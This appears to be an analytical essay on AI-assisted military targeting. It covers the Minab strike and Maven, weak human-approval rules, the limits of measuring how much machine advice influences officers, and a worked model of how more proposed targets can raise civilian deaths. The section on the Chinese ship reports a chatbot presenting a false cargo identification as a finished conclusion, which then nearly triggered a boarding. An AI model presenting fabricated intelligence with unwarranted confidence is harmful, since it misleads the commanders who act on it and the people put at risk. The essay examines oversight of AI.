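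Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, summarising Bloomberg, says that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. After the strike became known, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

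If the officials are right, the error at Minab was one of omission, which most of the experiments on strike decisions could not detect. It differs from the usual error of omission, in which a detector misses something it should have found. By Palantir's account, Maven wasn't meant to look for stale records, so the staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Telling them that Maven was 95% or 80% accurate would not have corrected their belief that it checked for stale records.

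There may have been an error of commission as well. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. EconoTimes is a minor outlet relaying another's reporting, so this detail needs confirmation. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision, but he did not claim to have witnessed it. The reporting as a whole does not establish that any AI system decided on the strike by itself.

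Even a careful reviewer could have missed the mistake. The recommendation and the database entry were both based on the old classification, so they would have matched when she compared them. She needed recent images or the 2019 note, and more time would have helped only if she had used it to check those.

The officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and an order to make the first assault overwhelming, which left less time to finalise targets. The wrong database entry was years old, and a list compiled by hand from the same database could also have included the school. But a slower process would probably have produced fewer targets for the first day, which might have left someone time to look at a new photograph. The published evidence does not establish which of these causes was necessary.

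A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in a second strike in Lamerd. This finding does not depend on whether software proposed the target.

### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. A chatbot had supplied the report's central claim. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

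Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* retells CNN's account in more detail. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military aircraft were already in the air when the operation stopped. The intelligence about the manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific. Neither the command nor the Pentagon has issued a statement about the incident.

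As the boarding approached, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had produced its contents and called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Keating considers CNN's account too thin to show how the error came to light. If a routine check before every boarding caught it, the safeguards worked, although very late, but if one official just happened to have doubts, the next false report might get through. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common rules for catching them.

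The chatbot's mistake reached the commanders in a report that carried a human name and looked like any other analyst's work, so they had no particular reason to distrust it as a machine's output. Israeli personnel using a replica of a targeting system were more willing to act on a human source than on a machine.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. That seems to fit this case. The chatbot presented its one false identification as a finished conclusion, which the analyst could pass on without tracing it to a document.

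### Approval buttons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

At a September 2026 hearing on AI in targeting, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of members of the House of Representatives, heard testimony that an approval button does not show that a person is in control. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the witnesses' wider concern that human approval may not be enough as AI takes on a greater role. Their concern is an argument, not a measurement of what operators do, but the experiments give it some support. In an experiment on labelling soldiers, for example, the software had already selected a label, and participants could confirm it without choosing one themselves.

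The main US rule on the subject, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It deals with autonomy in weapons, so it applies awkwardly to software that proposes a target for a person to approve. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process AI may be used.

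The directive has never clearly defined the phrase, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation told the two armed services committees that the executive can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. President Trump updated the directive in June 2026. His memorandum called for "rigorous oversight" but did not specify who would provide it or how, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that the update would increase the risk to civilians.

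Some Republicans are uneasy too. Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, said in May that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive was meant to handle, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

A bill that the Senate committee has approved would put the phrase into law and add specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. These records could be the most useful requirement, especially if they also covered which targets people refused and how long each review took, because an approval step alone doesn't show how often the reviewer refuses a target.

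Both chambers' defence bills also contain provisions meant to force the release of the Minab report. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) still proposed basic questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and protecting civilians.

### Why the reports cannot measure the effect of advice

Calculating how often reviewers refuse a machine's recommendations requires the number of recommendations as well as the number of strikes, but armies usually announce only the strikes. The United States had hit 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March. If Maven had recommended 5,600 targets and reviewers had refused all those that were not hit, they would have refused about 2%. If it had recommended 20,000, they would have refused more than 70%. Planners also drop targets for other reasons, such as a shortage of aircraft, so even both numbers would not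 give an exact refusal rate.

Measuring how much the machine's advice influences officers requires comparing their decisions with those of similar officers who decide without it, and nobody has published such a comparison from a war. Knowing exactly how often officers reject the advice would not be enough, because careful officers can agree with a good machine as often as officers who copy it.

Governments may be unable to identify which strikes involved AI. According to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), the US military, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Without that information, researchers cannot make even a crude comparison between assisted and unassisted strikes.

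Comparing one war, or one phase of a war, with another also does little to isolate the software's effect. According to Abraham, the Israeli army relied heavily on Lavender and had a permissive policy on casualties, soon after Hamas had killed about 1,200 people in Israel. More bystanders could have died because of the software, the policy, the desire for revenge or the scale of the campaign, and the reports give no way to separate these causes.

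The cases that reach the public are also unrepresentative. Journalists investigate a destroyed school or a boarding that nearly happened, but they seldom hear about a strike that an officer cancelled after software warned her about a clinic. Officers who object to a system have more reason to talk to reporters than those who think it works, and officials have reasons to defend it. When several officers describe the same brief check, their testimony is still decent evidence that such checks happened, but not of how common they were across the army or what the officers would have done without Lavender.

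An army could itself estimate how machine recommendations change its decisions. It could give a random sample of cases to a second team that sees the intelligence but not the recommendation, then compare what the two teams approve. This would take staff time during a war, but much less than reviewing every target twice.

### More recommendations, more deaths

Much of the debate about these systems concerns whether officers make worse decisions with a machine's help. Bystanders could be in more danger even if they do not. The expected number of civilian deaths is

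*N* × *a* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of targets proposed, *a* the share that officers approve, and *d* the average number of civilians killed per strike. The experiments on machine advice mostly concern *a*. In war, the largest change may be in *N*.

Shereshevsky, one of the researchers behind the Israeli replica experiments, considers this the more profound risk, though he says his argument is theoretical. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and attack everything they were allowed to. As an illustration, he compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, about 180 times as many. He and Yuval Shany argue that such capacity erodes restraint because it lets armies carry out many more of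 the attacks the law allows.

In this invented example, a team of analysts proposes 10 targets a week without software and 100 with it. The third row shows the result if the software also makes officers more selective and halves the civilian deaths per strike.

| | Targets proposed | Approved | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 10 | 60% | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |
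| Software, same decisions | 100 | 60% | 60 | 1.5 | 90 |
| Software, better decisions | 100 | 40% | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

In the second row, no decision is worse than before, but ten times as many civilians die. In the third row, officers refuse more often and each strike is less deadly, but civilian deaths are still more than three times what they were without the software. To keep deaths at 9, the product of the approval rate and the deaths per strike would have to fall by 90%. The proportionality rule would not prevent the increase, since it applies to each attack separately and every strike might comply.

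The example also assumes that the quality of review stays constant, which might be hard to achieve in practice. If the reviewers have 40 working hours a week in total, they can spend four hours on each of 10 targets but only 24 minutes on each of 100. The lack of time might harm legal review less than it harms judgments about whether a lawful strike is wise. According to War on the Rocks, British doctrine separates the two, with a legal adviser saying whether the force could strike and a policy adviser saying whether it should. A strike on a commander who is secretly negotiating a ceasefire might be lawful but unwise, and finding out about the negotiations takes time.

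The multiplication may be a poor forecast. An army may not have enough bombs and aircraft to attack ten times as many targets. Software might bring forward strikes that would have happened anyway, and if it shortened the war, fewer civilians might die overall. The added targets may also be less important than those the analysts would have found first. An officer who applies the proportionality rule properly should then refuse more of them, because the same expected harm is harder to justify for a low-ranking fighter than for a commander.

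Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without these systems, or would attack as widely as their staff could manage. One remedy he considers is a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use decision-support systems. The rule could make a strike presumptively illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or permit these strikes only against high-value targets. But he notes that armies would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that a fixed threshold could encourage the defending side to place more of its fighters among civilians.
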